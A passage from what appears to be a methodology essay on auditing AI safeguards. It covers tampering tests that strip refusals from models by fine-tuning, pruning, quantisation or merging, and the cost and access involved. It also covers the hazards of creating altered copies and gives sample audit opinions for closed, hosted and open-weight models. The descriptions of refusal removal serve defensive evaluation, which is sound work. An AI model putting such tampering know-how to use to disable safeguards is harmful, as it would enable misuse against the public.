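Testing an altered copy may take very few requests. If the copy complies with 90 percent of them, the chance that it refuses three random requests in a row is one in 1,000. Finding an effective way to alter the model is harder. Auditors can't use the sample-size formula to decide how many methods to try, because attackers don't choose methods at random and can share the ones that work.

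The auditor should therefore spend less effort testing extra requests and more testing different kinds of tampering. Besides fine-tuning and direct edits, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists methods such as pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and merging two models. Casper and colleagues find that no existing set of tests covers the full range, and that most research has focused on fine-tuning.

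If tampering removes the refusals, control risk for deliberate misuse is 100 percent. The altered copy may still be too weak to help an attacker much, which could justify a lower inherent risk. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued this way for releasing gpt-oss. If the auditor set inherent risk at 20 percent, detection risk could be 25 percent even with no reliance on refusals. The auditor would need strong evidence for the 20 percent, and couldn't count the same capability tests again as direct testing.

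### Cost and access

Individual tampering attacks often take little compute. In the study by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning a model took at most a few dozen passes through it, while the most compute-intensive automated search for a prompt took between 5,120 and 25,600. Trying many variations takes more compute. For example, repeating the main tests by Hossain and colleagues would take 360 runs for one model.

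An auditor may be able to use fewer attacks. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89 percent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the unlearned models. This suggests that a few attacks of different kinds could reveal much of what a larger set would, although the finding comes from versions of a single model. The auditor can also test the most capable models more thoroughly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and simplified evaluation for those well below them.

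Reading the answers also takes time. If an expert needs five minutes for each, 299 answers take about 25 hours and 179 take about 15. Relying on safety training would save about ten hours, a small gain if that reliance is mistaken. The saving grows when the auditor has to repeat the test for several subjects, languages and versions.

Access is a bigger obstacle than cost for unreleased models. Testing them requires the developer's cooperation, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that audits of open-weight systems need full access to weights and internal states. Staged release can give auditors time to test. Z.AI, for example, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

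If the provider of a closed model refuses to give an auditor the weights, the provider's staff could run the attacks on its own machines while the auditor chooses the methods and test requests and observes the work. The opinion should disclose this arrangement because it depends on the provider running the attacks properly. Legal terms can also hinder testing. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some use legal language or technical obstacles to hinder them.

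### The hazard of making altered models

To test whether someone can remove a model's refusals, an auditor may have to make a copy that answers harmful requests. If that copy leaked before the model's release, the audit could cause harm. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's secured machines, limiting who can use the copy, logging its use and deleting it afterwards. They can report how often the copy complied with harmful requests without publishing the method or the answers.

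Auditors don't always need to make the most dangerous version of a model. They can remove its refusals and use harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. This is less risky than training a model to excel at biological threats, as OpenAI did, but it also reveals less. If someone has already published an altered copy of the model, the auditor can test it first. Compliance is enough evidence not to rely on the refusals, but if the copy refuses, the person who altered it may simply have used a weak method.

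Running some tests could be a crime. In the United Kingdom, it is illegal to possess or generate child sexual abuse material, so an auditor can't freely check whether a model will produce it. AISI helped shape new legislation that will allow authorised organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. An auditor without authorisation would have to leave the subject out and say so in the opinion.

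### What each release route can support

| Release route | What safety training can support | Other controls to test | Changes that end the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Some reduction in direct testing of the version examined | Filters, account monitoring, response to jailbreaks, control over releases, security of the weights | New weights or settings, an unblocked universal jailbreak, theft or publication of the weights |
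| Hosted fine-tuning | For each customised version, only what tests of that version show | Screening of training data, added safety examples, tests before use, filters | Retraining that version, or weakening the provider's screening or tests |
| Open-weight model | Lower risk of harmful answers to people using unaltered copies, but no reliance against people who would alter them | Filtering of pretraining data, tampering evaluation, the decision to release | For unaltered copies, any change to the weights. For misuse, evidence that an altered copy can do more than the auditor found |

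For closed models, the auditor should report how many hours of expert effort a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards, separately from the failure rate on ordinary requests, which doesn't measure this. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer can enter those hours into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the safeguards deter people from misusing the system. The estimate also depends on the model's capabilities and on assumptions about attackers, so the auditor has to examine those too.

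Pretraining data filtering needs its own tampering test. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

Some changes should require new tests even if the model's name stays the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists among these changes material changes to training data, post-training methods, model architecture, access to tools and how the developer releases the model. A favourable opinion on a closed model would therefore no longer apply if the provider published the same weights.

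### Sample conclusions

The following drafts are illustrative. The first uses the figures from the worked example and assumes that every test came back clean.

**Closed model**

> The auditor tested version A with the provider's filters and settings in place. After testing the provider's controls, the auditor relied on safety training and so reduced direct testing from 299 requests to 179. None of the 179 produced a harmful answer. In the auditor's opinion, the safeguards were effective against ordinary requests on the subjects listed. This opinion does not cover new jailbreaks. It no longer applies if the provider changes the weights or settings, or if anyone outside the company obtains the weights.

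A reader can see from this how much the auditor relied on safety training. The auditor would give the results of jailbreak testing separately.

**Hosted fine-tuning**

> The auditor examined how the provider screens training data and tests customised versions, and repeated those tests on a random sample of versions. In the auditor's opinion, the provider's process was effective during the period in withholding versions that failed its refusal tests. The opinion on the standard model does not extend to customised versions. The auditor did not test for harmful behaviour that a customer had hidden.

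This opinion is about the provider's process, so it gives a customer no direct assurance about its own version.

**Open-weight model**

> The released model refused the harmful requests in the auditor's sample. Testers then removed most of its refusals with published methods, so the auditor did not rely on safety training to prevent deliberate misuse. The modified model remained below the agreed danger threshold in every capability test. The conclusion on misuse depends on those tests and covers only attackers with the skills and budget described. It may not hold if someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

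The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service. An auditor could do this by giving a range for the altered model's capability and stating how close the top of the range comes to the threshold. If the altered model crosses the threshold, the auditor can't use the favourable wording, however well the released version refuses harmful requests. The framework recommends full open release only if the remaining risk is acceptable for modified versions as well as the original.
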